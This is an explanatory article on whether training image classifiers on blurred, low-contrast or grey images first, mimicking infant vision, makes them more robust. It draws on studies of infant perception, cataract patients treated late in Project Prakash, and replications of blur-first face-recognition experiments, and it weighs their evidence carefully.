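# Can training curricula modelled on infant vision make AI systems more robust?

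## How infant vision develops and how machine robustness is measured

In machine vision, a developmental curriculum is a training schedule that changes the quality of the input in the order in which infant perception matures. A neural network sees blurred, faint or grey pictures first and sharp, coloured ones later. The idea comes from developmental psychology. Newborns see little detail, need strong contrast and have almost no colour vision, but as adults they can recognize objects in fog, dim light and bad photographs, where neural networks often fail. Some researchers suspect that limited early vision contributes to this later robustness, and since 2018 they have tested the idea by training networks on similarly degraded images first.

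### What infants can see

Babies cannot read an eye chart, so researchers rely on their preference for looking at patterns. Maurer describes the procedure in *Visual Development*. The baby faces a grey field with black-and-white stripes on one side and a plain patch on the other, and the experimenter narrows the stripes until the baby no longer turns to them reliably. The narrowest stripes that still attract the baby's gaze give its visual acuity, the finest detail an eye can resolve. Newborns need stripes about 40 times wider than the adult limit. This is equivalent to about 20/800 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 800. Acuity improves eightfold in the first six months, to roughly 20/100, and then improves slowly towards the adult level over another six or seven years. Modelling papers tend to use a slightly better figure for newborns, 20/600.

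Contrast sensitivity is the ability to detect faint differences in brightness. The test is much the same, except that the stripes stay the same width and become fainter. Newborns respond only to wide stripes, and even then the contrast must be more than 100 times what an adult needs. As Maurer explains, a young baby can make out the eyes and hairline of a face but not the nose.

Sensitivity also depends on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a pattern that fit into a given width. People detect faint patterns best at middling frequencies. Dekker, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the spatial contrast sensitivity function (CSF) during childhood*, pooled 1,928 published sensitivity curves and added tests of 98 children and 50 adults. Earlier work had found that peak sensitivity rises about tenfold during the first year. They found that it only doubles between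 the ages of 4 and 18, with nine-tenths of that gain complete by 12. At least half of the later gain, and possibly all of it, could come from factors such as lapses of concentration during the test. This matters for curricula that continue into adulthood, because the later part of the curve may partly reflect children's attention rather than their vision.

Colour vision appears early but takes years to mature. According to Maule, Skelton and Franklin (2023), in *The Development of Color Perception and Cognition*, electrical responses over the visual cortex appear at around 4 weeks for red-green patterns and at 6 to 8 weeks for blue-yellow ones, and infants have colour vision based on all three types of cone cell by two or three months. The threshold for telling a colour from grey then roughly halves with each doubling of age until late adolescence. Whether colour matures before acuity therefore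 depends on the measure. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* puts colour first because infants of four to six months already tell hues apart much as adults do, but that order would be wrong for very pale colours.

Researchers are less sure which parts of the visual system limit infant vision than how well infants see. In the newborn's fovea, the central patch of retina that handles detail, the cones are short, wide and far apart, and Maurer cites an estimate that they transmit light 350 times less efficiently than an adult's. In computer models, the immature retina accounts for much, but not all, of the newborn's poor acuity and contrast sensitivity. Maurer attributes the rest to the pathway from the retina to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Drawing on recordings from infant monkeys, Kiorpes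 and Movshon (2013) conclude that the main limits lie in later visual areas. They argue that retinal changes after birth set no important limit on what young macaques can do, and that neurons in the first two cortical visual areas mature while the animals' behaviour still lags well behind.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Maurer's retinal figures concern newborns and the monkey evidence covers the months that follow. But the disagreement matters for the whole analogy, because blurring a network's input places the entire limit at the front of the system. If fine detail reaches an infant's early visual cortex and goes unused further on, that cortex does not learn from coarse images as the network does. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed simulation of infant sight so far in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*.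 They used behavioural measurements that combine retinal and cortical limits, and left separating the two to later work.

### How a network learns, and what blur removes

An image classifier uses pixel values to calculate a score for each category it can name. The calculation depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random. In each training step, the network processes a batch of labelled pictures, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and an epoch is one pass through all the training pictures. In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) used a typical set-up. They trained AlexNet, an old and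 much-studied network, for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and then tested it on 50,000 others.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, 11 pixels by 11 in AlexNet's first layer. The network slides the grid across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath and adds up the results. The sum is large wherever the picture resembles the pattern in the grid, such as a vertical edge that is light on the left and dark on the right. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to more complicated patterns.

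A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. Neuroscientists use the same term for neurons, and papers in this area also use it for the pattern inside a first-layer filter. The filter is a grid whose size the designer fixes before training, so "larger receptive fields" after blurred training means broader patterns within the grid, such as one wide light-dark boundary where there might otherwise have been several thin stripes. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, enlarged the grid to 22 by 22 pixels partly to leave room for such patterns.

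Experimenters imitate poor acuity with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights fall off along a bell curve whose width, in pixels, is sigma (σ). Blur removes fine texture but preserves the coarse layout, because a pattern with a spatial frequency of f cycles per pixel keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²f²) of its contrast. For example, in a picture 100 pixels wide blurred with a σ of 4, stripes that repeat three times across the picture keep about 75% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat fifteen times keep less than 0.1%.

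That example matches a newborn. By the reckoning that Lu and colleagues adopt, a person with 20/600 vision can resolve about 15 cycles across an object that fills 15 degrees of the visual field, against 450 for a person with 20/20 vision. They convert any acuity x, written as a fraction, into a blur for an image w pixels wide:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

For a 100-pixel image, this gives a σ of 4 at 20/600 and about 0.7 at 20/100, the level of a six-month-old. σ depends as much on image width as on acuity. On AlexNet's 227-pixel images, a σ of 4 corresponds to roughly 20/260, which is much sharper than newborn sight, so two papers that both report "σ = 4" may have used different amounts of blur.

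### The adaptive initial degradation hypothesis

The hypothesis is that poor early sensory input helps perception become robust later. *Butterfly effects in perceptual development* is a review devoted to it. The US National Eye Institute used an earlier name, the "initial impoverishment benefit hypothesis", when it publicized the first network experiment in 2018.

In the proposed mechanism, training first on blurred pictures teaches a network to rely on overall shape. Blurred pictures contain no fine texture, so filters tuned to it do nothing to reduce the loss. Training pushes the filters towards broad patterns instead, and the later layers learn to identify objects from those patterns. When sharp pictures are introduced, relying on shape already works reasonably well, and the network continues to do so while it learns to use finer detail. A network that starts with sharp pictures doesn't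 need to learn to rely on shape, because local texture is often enough to identify the object.

The last step, in which early habits survive later training, is the weakest. Nothing in ordinary training protects weights learned early. If turning a broad filter into a fine one reduces error on sharp images, the algorithm will do so, and the network will forget what it learned before. Brains become less plastic with age, which might protect early learning. An experimenter can imitate this by lowering the learning rate partway through training.

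Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) describe two competing explanations for the human evidence, which comes from children whose cataracts surgeons removed months or years after birth. The standard explanation is that the brain needs to encounter faces during an early critical period, which these children missed. The newer one is that their sight began at an unnaturally high acuity, so they never had the usual early period of blurry vision.

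The general idea is older than either and is often called "starting small". Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny proposed in 1982 that the limits of infant senses help organize the developing brain. Elissa Newport later argued that children learn language well partly because they can take in only small pieces of it at a time. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a neural network learned complex grammar only when it began with simple sentences or a short memory.

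As babies develop, the content of what they see changes, as well as its quality. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, describe a natural curriculum in which close-up faces dominate the first months and hands holding objects dominate later. Researchers could train a network on sharp images in that order, so any benefit from the order would not be evidence that blur helps.

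### Schedules that separate order from exposure

A network trained on blurred images will probably handle blurred images better, whatever order it saw them in. An experiment testing the hypothesis has to separate the effect of order from the effect of exposure, so researchers compare several training schedules.

| Schedule | What the network receives | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clear throughout | Sharp, full-colour images in every epoch | Ordinary baseline |
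| Degraded throughout | Blurred or grey images in every epoch | Exposure to degraded images only |
| Degraded then clear | For example, 50 epochs of blurred images and then 50 of sharp ones | The developmental curriculum; with blur, "blur-first training" |
| Clear then degraded | The same halves in reverse | Equal exposure, opposite order |
| Mixed | Degraded and clear images interleaved from start to finish | Exposure to both without a developmental order |
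| Shuffled | The curriculum's own levels of degradation in random order | Equal exposure, order removed |

The first four are the regimens that Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha compared in their study of plasticity. Comparing the curriculum with clear-throughout training cannot show that order matters, because the two networks also differ in exposure. The reversed schedule removes this difference but ends on degraded images. If the network forgets, it forgets the clear images, so a poor score on sharp test images may reflect only what it trained on last.

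The cleanest comparison is between the curriculum and a shuffled-order control. Lu and colleagues ran such a control by scrambling the simulated levels of acuity, contrast and colour over the course of training. Both networks then train on the same degradations in the same amounts, so any reliable difference between them must come from order. But the curriculum always finishes with clear images and a shuffled schedule may not, so the comparison can't show whether the degraded images at the start or the clear ones at the end caused the difference.

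Mixed training is about as simple to run as a curriculum, so an engineer who only wants a robust classifier has little reason to train in developmental order unless it works better than mixing.

### What the robustness scores measure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a classifier trained on clear daylight photographs might be used on photographs taken in snow. High accuracy on held-out daylight photographs does not guarantee high accuracy on the snow photographs.

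Corruption benchmarks measure robustness by damaging ordinary test images in standard ways. Lu and colleagues, for example, used sixteen corruptions, four each of noise, blur, weather and loss of image quality, at five levels of severity. A network trained on blurred images has already seen images similar to those in the four blur tests, so gains on noise or snow are better evidence that it has become more robust in general.

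The usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE), or error averaged over the standard corruptions, and it comes in two versions. Some papers take a plain average of the error rates. Others follow Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, whose 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C made the measure popular, and divide the model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption before averaging:

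mCE = average over corruptions of (model's error ÷ AlexNet's error)

Suppose a model errs on 60% of noisy images and 40% of blurred ones. Its plain average error is 50%. If AlexNet errs on 90% and 80%, the ratios of the model's error to AlexNet's are 0.67 and 0.50, which average to a normalized mCE of 58%. mCE values from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same formula, corruptions and images.

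An adversarial attack is a small image change computed to make a model err. The perturbation size, epsilon (ε), limits how large the change can be, often to a level a person would not notice. Corruptions such as snow are not tailored to any model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular model's performance, so a model that is robust to corruptions may not be robust to attacks.

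Shape bias measures how a model decides, and only indirectly how well it copes. The test images give conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

If a network labels 200 such images and names the shape 60 times, the texture 90 times and something else 50 times, its shape bias is 60/150, or 0.40. Lu and colleagues give about 0.96 for human adults and 0.2 to 0.4 for typical networks. (Child psychologists use the same phrase for something else, a two-year-old's habit of extending a new word to objects of the same shape.)

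The formula leaves out the 50 answers that matched neither cue, so a weak model can still score high. A network that named the shape 20 times, the texture 5 times and something else 175 times would score 0.80, twice as high as the first network, while recognizing a third as many shapes.

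## Children who gained sight late after cataract surgery

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. Some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes, which let light in but stop any pattern from reaching the retina. Surgeons remove the cloudy lens, and a contact lens or an implant then focuses light in its place. Babies have this surgery within months of birth where eye care is good, but elsewhere a child may wait ten years or more.

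Researchers cannot ethically deprive a baby of sight, so they study children who gained sight late to learn what early vision contributes to later vision. These children missed the start of visual development, and psychologists can test years after surgery which visual skills are still impaired. Supporters of the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis add that these children skip the blurred phase of newborn vision, because a ten-year-old's eyes are much more mature than a newborn's.

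Children treated late skip the blurred phase of normal infant vision, but babies treated early still go through it. Maurer, Lewis and colleagues (1999) measured infants' acuity immediately after treatment and found it no better than a normal newborn's. It improved significantly over the next month, with some gain after as little as an hour of sight. The blurred phase in these babies therefore comes later than usual and probably passes quickly.

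### Faces and shapes after surgery in infancy

The best-known result concerns faces. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested 14 people aged 9 to 21 who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes. They had received corrective lenses 62 to 187 days after birth and had at least nine years of visual experience after that. In each trial, participants saw one face for a fifth of a second, then saw another and judged whether the two were the same. The researchers made one set of faces by slightly moving the eyes and mouth of a single face, and the other set by replacing its eyes and mouth with those of other people.

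In the results as first published, the patients answered 62% of the trials testing the spacing of facial features correctly, compared with 81% for people of the same age with normal sight. Guessing would give 50%. On the trials testing the shape of the features, the patients scored 80% and the comparison group 79%. When the faces were upside down, the comparison group also did badly on spacing, at 59%, and the patients' 55% was not reliably worse. The patients therefore lacked the skill at judging spacing that most people have with upright faces.

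The patients' eyesight at the time of testing does not seem to explain their difficulty judging spacing. Their median acuity was 20/40, and those with better acuity did no better on spacing. The same researchers later tested people born with a cataract in only one eye, who could use their good eye during the test. In early infancy each eye sends its signals mainly to the opposite half of the brain, so a cataract in the left eye mostly deprives the right hemisphere of visual input. Ten people born with a left-eye cataract were about as bad at judging spacing as people who had cataracts in both eyes, while ten born with a right-eye cataract performed normally.

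People with normal sight also process faces holistically: they see the face as a whole and find it hard to attend to one part. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2004), in *Impairment in Holistic Face Processing Following Early Visual Deprivation*, measured this by joining the top half of one face to the bottom half of another. Participants judged whether two such faces had the same top half. When the halves were aligned, people with normal sight correctly recognized identical tops only 56% of the time, because the different bottoms made the tops look different too. When the halves were offset, they scored 86%. Twelve cataract patients scored 76% either way. Poor eyesight could hardly explain why the patients did better than people with normal sight when the halves were aligned.

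According to Le Grand and colleagues, Sybil Geldart and colleagues found that similar patients could still match facial expressions, lip movements and direction of gaze, but had trouble recognizing a face from a new angle. Adélaïde de Heering and Daphne Maurer reported in 2012 that holistic processing may recover in adulthood, although adult patients remain less sensitive to the spacing of facial features.

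Some of the impairments extend beyond faces. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals with a history of congenital visual deprivation* summarizes work by Lisa Putzar and colleagues on illusory contours, the edges that people see where gaps in surrounding figures suggest a shape. Their patients had surgery between 1 and 17 months of age, and those who had gone without sight for more than five or six months were impaired at perceiving these contours. Ayelet McKyton and colleagues extended the finding to patients treated much later. If a brain never learned to combine information over large areas, it should struggle with tasks like joining separate pieces into a shape.

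The ability to recognize kinds of objects is more resilient to early blindness than the processing of simple visual features. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, scanned the brains of adults whose cataracts had blocked their sight for 3 to 143 days after birth. Activity in their primary visual cortex carried less information about these features than it did in adults with normal sight. But in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex, a later region that distinguishes kinds of objects, activity separated faces, bodies, houses, tools and words as well as it did in adults with normal sight.

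Many cataract patients also have nystagmus, involuntary and repetitive eye movements that might disturb their vision and the scans. Mattioni and colleagues estimated each person's eye movements from the scans and removed their effect. They also showed other adults pictures altered to imitate the patients' acuity and nystagmus. The altered pictures reduced the information in both brain regions, but the patients had a deficit only in the earlier one. So the patients' pattern probably reflects how their brains developed and not just what they could see in the scanner.

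The researchers then ran a simulation with AlexNet. A network trained and tested on degraded pictures distinguished the categories in its later layers about as well as one trained and tested on clear pictures, while a network trained on clear pictures and tested on degraded ones did worse. The first network was not trained on clear pictures after the degraded ones, so its success came from exposure to degraded pictures rather than from a developmental order. The scans also provide no evidence about the deficit that Le Grand and colleagues found, because telling a face from a house is much easier than telling two similar faces apart.

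### Project Prakash

Much of the evidence on children treated late comes from Project Prakash, led by Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project finds children in India with treatable blindness, arranges surgery and tracks how their sight develops. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that the project had screened over 40,000 children and provided surgery to over 400.

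The project became famous for its answer to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in the seventeenth century, whether a blind person who knew objects by touch would recognize them on first seeing them. The Prakash children could not do this immediately after surgery, but some became proficient within about a week. Sinha and colleagues take this and similar findings as evidence that the brain stays adaptable well beyond infancy.

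Recovery is uneven. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 studies of people who lost sight in their first year and went without it for at least two years. Colour perception, simple shapes, telling faces from other things and recognizing the movement of living bodies held up well. Acuity, contrast sensitivity, the perception of overall motion and the coordination of sight with movement stayed impaired. The reviewers also suspected lasting problems with faces and complex objects, but the median study had only four participants. Prakash patients depend on colour more than other children do when they recognize objects, which is one reason researchers have tried training networks on grey images first.

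Even the spared ability to detect faces may be incomplete. In Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025), *Impaired rapid neural face categorization after reversing long-lasting congenital blindness*, participants watched six images a second, and every fifth image was a face. An electrical brain response at the same rate as the faces, 1.2 times a second, shows that the brain is distinguishing them from the other images. The patients had this response, but it was weaker and later than normal.

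### Following face and object recognition after surgery

The most direct human test of the missing-blur explanation comes from the same project. *Face-specific identification impairments following sight-providing treatment* (Gilad-Gutnick et al., 2024) followed 36 patients who had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23, at about 12 on average. The researchers divided the patients by how well they could see just before surgery. One group saw worse than a newborn, defined as worse than 20/850, and had little or no pattern vision. The other group saw at least as well as a newborn, although all were still well within the range of legal blindness.

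The reasoning was that patients who had newborn-level sight before surgery had, in effect, gone through a blurred phase. Surgery then sharpened their vision, so their sight developed in roughly the normal order. The others went from almost no sight to an acuity much better than a newborn's. If early blur teaches the brain to combine information over large areas, the first group should learn to recognize both faces and objects. The second group should learn to recognize objects, which they can identify from local details, but not faces.

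Each patient took two memory tests, each with a face version and an object version. In one, the patient studied eight faces or flowers and then picked the familiar one from each of 24 pairs. In the other, the patient studied six faces or bicycles one at a time, from three angles, and after each one picked it out from a set of three. To measure how much poor acuity alone would lower scores, the researchers gave the same tests to 29 children with normal sight who wore blurring goggles.

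Before surgery, the patients whose vision was worse than a newborn's performed at about chance on all four tests. Three or more years after surgery, when their acuity averaged 20/178, they had improved on flowers and bicycles but on neither face test. Children wearing goggles that reduced their acuity to 20/200 did significantly better than these patients on both face tests, while the differences on the object tests were not significant. Blurred vision at the time of testing therefore cannot account for the patients' difficulty with faces. The goggles did not imitate nystagmus, but it isn't obvious why unsteady eyes would impair memory for faces but not for bicycles.

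The patients with newborn-level sight improved on both faces and objects. Before surgery they were no better at faces than the other patients, and after surgery the two groups had similar acuity. The missing-blur explanation predicts this pattern. Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues favour it, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out a critical period.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. The argument requires the two groups to differ in how their face recognition improved relative to their object recognition, but that difference was not significant on either type of task. The researchers attribute this to small samples, which also varied between test dates. They relied instead on comparing each group with its own earlier scores, without correcting for multiple comparisons. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the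 groups differ.

The division into groups is also a problem, because the researchers measured acuity just before surgery, when most patients were well past infancy, and it may have been different in the first months of life. Residual sight also varies a great deal. In *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, a study of 20 Ethiopian patients, acuity before surgery ranged from 0.06 to 3.40 cycles per degree, or about 20/10,000 to 20/180 if 20/20 vision corresponds to 30 cycles per degree. Some of these patients' cataracts had been partly absorbed, so a patient's residual sight at twelve may be better than it was at birth.

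Even with perfect measurements of acuity in infancy, the comparison would not separate the effect of early blur from the effect of more visual experience. The patients who had a blurred phase were also the only ones with any pattern vision before surgery, so they had years more practice at seeing, some of it perhaps at the age when the brain most needs it. Comparing a network trained on blurred and then clear images with one trained on fewer images of any kind would have the same problem.

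### A missed critical period or a missing blurred phase

On the critical-period account, the brain may need patterned input well before the skill that depends on it appears. Lewis and Maurer conclude in *Effects of Early Pattern Deprivation on Visual Development* that early input preserves the neural basis for abilities that emerge only later. Researchers call the delayed damage from missing this input a "sleeper effect". On the missing-blur account, the damage comes instead from the sharpness of the first images.

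The two accounts often predict the same outcome, as this comparison shows.

| Patients | Critical period | Missing blur | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated in early infancy, starting at a newborn's acuity | Lasting deficits | Few deficits, if a late and short blurred phase is enough | Lasting deficits with faces |
| Treated late, with newborn-level sight before surgery | Better outcome, if they had that sight in infancy | Better outcome | Faces improved, in a small sample |
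| Cataracts that formed after infancy | Early-forming skills spared | Skills that depend on early blur spared | Overall motion spared, acuity harmed |
| Treated late, then given temporary blurring lenses | Little or no benefit | Possible benefit, if the brain is still plastic enough | Only a proposal so far |

Babies treated in their first months provide the strongest evidence against the idea that missing early blurred vision fully explains the children's difficulties. These babies start with a newborn's acuity, yet the patients in the 2001 study had lasting trouble with faces after as little as two months without sight. Acuity may rise too quickly after treatment for the blurred phase to have its effect, but no one has shown how long that phase would have to last.

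Patients whose cataracts formed later had both early input and early blur, so their results can't show which of the two matters. They do show that early vision protects some skills and not others. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes work in which Dave Ellemberg and colleagues tested the perception of overall motion, which requires combining many small movements. People deprived of vision from birth for three to eight months did much worse than people who lost their sight after a period of normal vision, even though some of the second group went without it for longer. But Maurer and Lewis (2001) report that cataracts formed after birth also harm acuity, so early blurred vision doesn't protect it.

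The missing-blur account is attractive because a weakness in combining information over large areas would explain why patients have trouble with the spacing of facial features, holistic processing and overall motion, and why recognition from local features survives. However, the patients in the 2001 study were normal at telling geometric patterns apart by the position of a feature inside them, a task that should have exposed a general difficulty with spatial relations. The task may have been too easy, or the deficit may be specific to faces.

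Children who gain sight late also miss the period when close-up faces are most common. According to Smith and Slone, faces are in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour of a young infant's visual experience, but only about 6 minutes by the first birthday. Experimenters can separate the effect of missing faces from that of blur by raising monkeys with otherwise ordinary vision but no sight of faces. Mattioni and colleagues cite one such experiment in which the monkeys did not develop brain regions specialized for faces. In another, monkeys raised without seeing faces could still tell individual faces apart, so the importance of early exposure to faces also remains uncertain.

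### Infants and adults with normal sight

Studying healthy infants avoids the complications of cataracts. Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues (2024) scanned 134 awake infants, aged two or nine months, and 24 adults while they looked at pictures from 12 categories (*The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy on Developing Ventral Visual Stream Representations*, a conference abstract). They also trained six copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each with a different amount of blur. They then examined whether pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also did so in each network.

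The two-month-olds resembled the networks trained with heavier blur more than the nine-month-olds and adults did. Blurring the pictures only during testing made little difference, so the resemblance seems to depend on what the networks learned and not just on the images they were shown. This is some evidence that low acuity shapes how a young brain represents objects. But each network trained at one fixed level of blur, and the researchers did not test whether infants with blurrier early vision grew up to recognize things better. The effect of blur at two months could be a temporary limitation that later experience removes.

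In adults, learning through blur seems to do harm. The Ophthalmologist describes an experiment published in 2025 by researchers at North Dakota State University, in which participants learned to identify two unfamiliar faces and then took a recognition test. Some wore goggles that simulated cataracts, with acuity of 20/100 to 20/200, throughout the experiment. Others wore them only while learning, only during the test, or not at all.

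The adults who learned faces through blurring goggles needed three times as many blocks of training to reach the required standard. When they took the test without the goggles, they did no better than people who had learned with clear sight and took the test through blur. They were also worse with new faces that they had seen only clearly. Blurred-then-clear experience, the order the hypothesis recommends, thus brought no advantage. This counts against any general rule that blurred practice improves recognition once images become clear. It doesn't refute a hypothesis about infancy, because these adults already had mature visual systems and years of experience with faces.

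Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues ask whether deliberately blurring patients' vision straight after surgery would help them learn to combine information over larger areas. If researchers randomly assigned late-treated children to receive the blur or not, both groups would have missed the same early input and would differ mainly in how sharp their first images were. If the blur helped with faces, that would be much better evidence for the missing-blur account than any comparison of existing patients. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the children's brains might be too old by then to benefit from blur.

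The human evidence alone gives fairly firm support to the claim that some face skills need patterned vision early in life, but only tentative support to the claim that this vision needs to be blurred. Testing the second claim directly would require people who saw sharply from birth and otherwise lived normal lives. No such people exist, but researchers can train a neural network on sharp images from the start.

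## A face recognition network trained from blurred to sharp images

The researchers behind Project Prakash trained a network to recognize faces under several schedules, some of which began with blurred pictures (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018, *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*). They took the result as support for the missing-blur account of the cataract patients' trouble with faces, and recommended blur-first training to improve face recognition software. Within four months, Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the experiment. They got the same results but argued that these supported neither conclusion.

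### Four schedules and a range of blur

The network was a version of AlexNet that took pictures 100 pixels wide and had first-layer filters of 22 by 22 pixels. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, Katzhendler and Weinshall rebuilt it and trained it on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. They kept the 438 people who had at least 100 pictures each, used 100 pictures per person and converted them to greyscale. The network trained on 90% of these 43,800 pictures and was tested on the rest. It had to name the person in each picture, which a random guess would get right about once in 438 tries.

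Each network trained for 500 epochs. The blur-first network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then on sharp ones for 250. A second network did the reverse, a third trained only on sharp faces, and a fourth only on blurred ones. The blur had a σ of 4, which roughly matches a newborn's acuity at this image size, and even people can hardly tell faces apart through it. The researchers tested every network at blur levels from σ = 0 (sharp) to σ = 4 and compared accuracy over the whole range.

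By that measure, blur-first training was the best of the four, both in the original experiment and in Katzhendler and Weinshall's ten repetitions. But the network trained only on sharp images did better than the blur-first network on sharp photographs. The blur-first network did best overall because it could still recognize blurred faces after 250 epochs without any in its training. This is generalization, since the test included levels of blur that the network had never trained on. However, blur was the only kind of damage tested, so the result is little evidence of robustness to noise or bad weather.

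*NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (National Eye Institute, 2018) reports that the reversed schedule did poorly and sharp-only training did worst. This ranking depends on including blurred test images. If the task were to recognize only sharp photographs, sharp-only training would rank ahead of blur-first training.

Vogelsang and colleagues also examined the first-layer filters and found broader patterns in the network that began with blurred faces. The National Eye Institute reported that the filters stayed broad after training switched to sharp images, and that even a fairly short period of blur produced them. Such filters may help a network take in a face as a whole, which is the proposed link to the children.

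Blur broadened the filters no matter when in training the researchers introduced it, which fits the hypothesis less well. The network trained from sharp to blurred images presumably had broad filters too, yet it performed poorly, so broad filters do not guarantee good recognition.

### Mixed training as the missing control

Katzhendler and Weinshall first considered why anyone would test a network on blurred images. Adults with good eyesight rarely need to identify a heavily blurred photograph, but they do see distant faces, which show less detail. If this makes blurred images a fair test of a mature visual system, then the system must also encounter such images while it is learning. This applies equally to a child after cataract surgery, who sees both distant and close faces from the first day after the operation. The sharp-only network is therefore the wrong model of that child, and a network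 trained on sharp and blurred images together would be a better one.

Their premise is sound, and *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* gives two reasons for it besides distance: the eye is often focused at the wrong distance, and vision is much coarser away from the centre of gaze. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* uses the second reason to justify training on many levels of blur at once, because ordinary vision always contains several levels of detail.

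Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore added a fifth schedule, mixed training. They doubled the training set so that it held a sharp and a blurred copy of every photograph, but kept the number of training steps per epoch the same. Over 500 epochs, the network went through each set of copies about 250 times, as the blur-first network did, so the two networks differed only in the order of the images.

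Mixed training beat blur-first training at every level of blur, including none. The result on sharp photographs is the most telling, because forgetting should have favoured the blur-first network there. That network had spent the second half of its training only on sharp faces, and it had trained on as many of them in total as the mixed network. Its worse results on blurred photographs could be due to forgetting, since it had trained on no blurred faces for 250 epochs.

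A possible reason is that the blurred copies worked as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered versions of the training pictures to keep a network from memorizing them. With only about 90 training pictures per person, memorizing is a serious risk. Mixed training provides this protection until the end, while the blur-first network loses it halfway through.

If mixed training represents the treated child, the model of a child with normal sight must also change. Such a child sees only blurred images at first, and later sees both blurred and sharp ones. Katzhendler and Weinshall imitated this by training a network on blurred faces for 250 epochs, then on a mix of blurred and sharp faces for 500. Despite the extra 250 epochs, this network was less accurate across the whole range of blur than one given only the 500 epochs of mixed training.

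The paper's title refers to local minima, which may explain the result. A local minimum is a set of weights from which any small change increases the loss, so training tends to settle there even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Where a network settles depends on where it starts, and 250 epochs of heavy blur may give it a bad starting point. This is a guess, because the experiment measured accuracy and not the shape of the loss, and it included only three runs of each network. The critique doesn't depend on this explanation, because the hypothesis predicts that an early blurred phase will help, and in this comparison it lowered accuracy.

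### Distant faces are small as well as blurred

Blur only roughly imitates distance. A face across the street looks small, while a blurred photograph shows a large face without its detail. Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated their tests with shrunken photographs, some only 12% of the original width, placed in the middle of an empty frame. They chose the sizes to remove about as much detail as the blur had. In these tests, the blur-first network lost its advantage and did worse than the network trained only on sharp faces at every size.

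This may be because filters that suit large blurred faces are a poor match for small ones. A light-dark pattern that repeats three times across a face 100 pixels wide has a spatial frequency of 0.03 cycles per pixel. Blur weakens the pattern a little but doesn't change its frequency, so broad filters can detect it. If the face shrinks to 20 pixels wide, the pattern's frequency rises to 0.15 cycles per pixel, and detecting it takes finer filters. At 12 pixels wide, the whole face is smaller than a single first-layer filter.

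The networks in this test had never trained on small faces, so Katzhendler and Weinshall also trained new ones that had. One network saw ordinary photographs for 500 epochs, each with a 50% chance of being shrunk. The other saw blurred faces for 250 epochs and then the same mixture of sizes for 250. The network without the blurred phase did at least as well at every size. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with mixed training, because that network spent twice as long on the kind of picture used in the test, which may explain some of its lead.

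These results weaken the argument from distance in humans too, since a distant face also makes a smaller image on the retina. Vogelsang and Vogelsang (2023), in *Recognizing distant faces*, call recognizing distant objects one of the visual system's primary tasks and note that most face research has used short, fixed distances. But recognizing distant faces is a different ability from recognizing large blurred ones, which people mostly see out of focus or at the edge of vision. Blurred test images are still relevant to those cases, but this is a narrower justification than the original one.

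### Whether broad filters are useful elsewhere

In the 2018 proposal, blur was a means of learning to combine information over large areas. Katzhendler and Weinshall therefore tested whether the features learned in blur-first training were more useful for other tasks that seem to require a view of the whole picture. They used feature transfer, a standard method in which the experimenter stops training the network, feeds it pictures from a new task and records the activity in one of its layers. A simple classifier then learns the new task from those recordings alone. If the classifier does well, the layer must already contain information useful for that task.

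Katzhendler and Weinshall tried three new tasks: recognizing people who were not in the original training set, telling apart 67 kinds of indoor scene, and telling apart 102 kinds of flower. On faces, features from sharp-only training did clearly better than those from blur-first training. Sharp-only features also did better on the other two tasks, although training on faces helped only somewhat with scenes and very little with flowers. To check whether a σ of 4 was too much blur, they repeated the face test with weaker blur in the first phase. The gap narrowed as the blur decreased, but sharp-only training stayed ahead.

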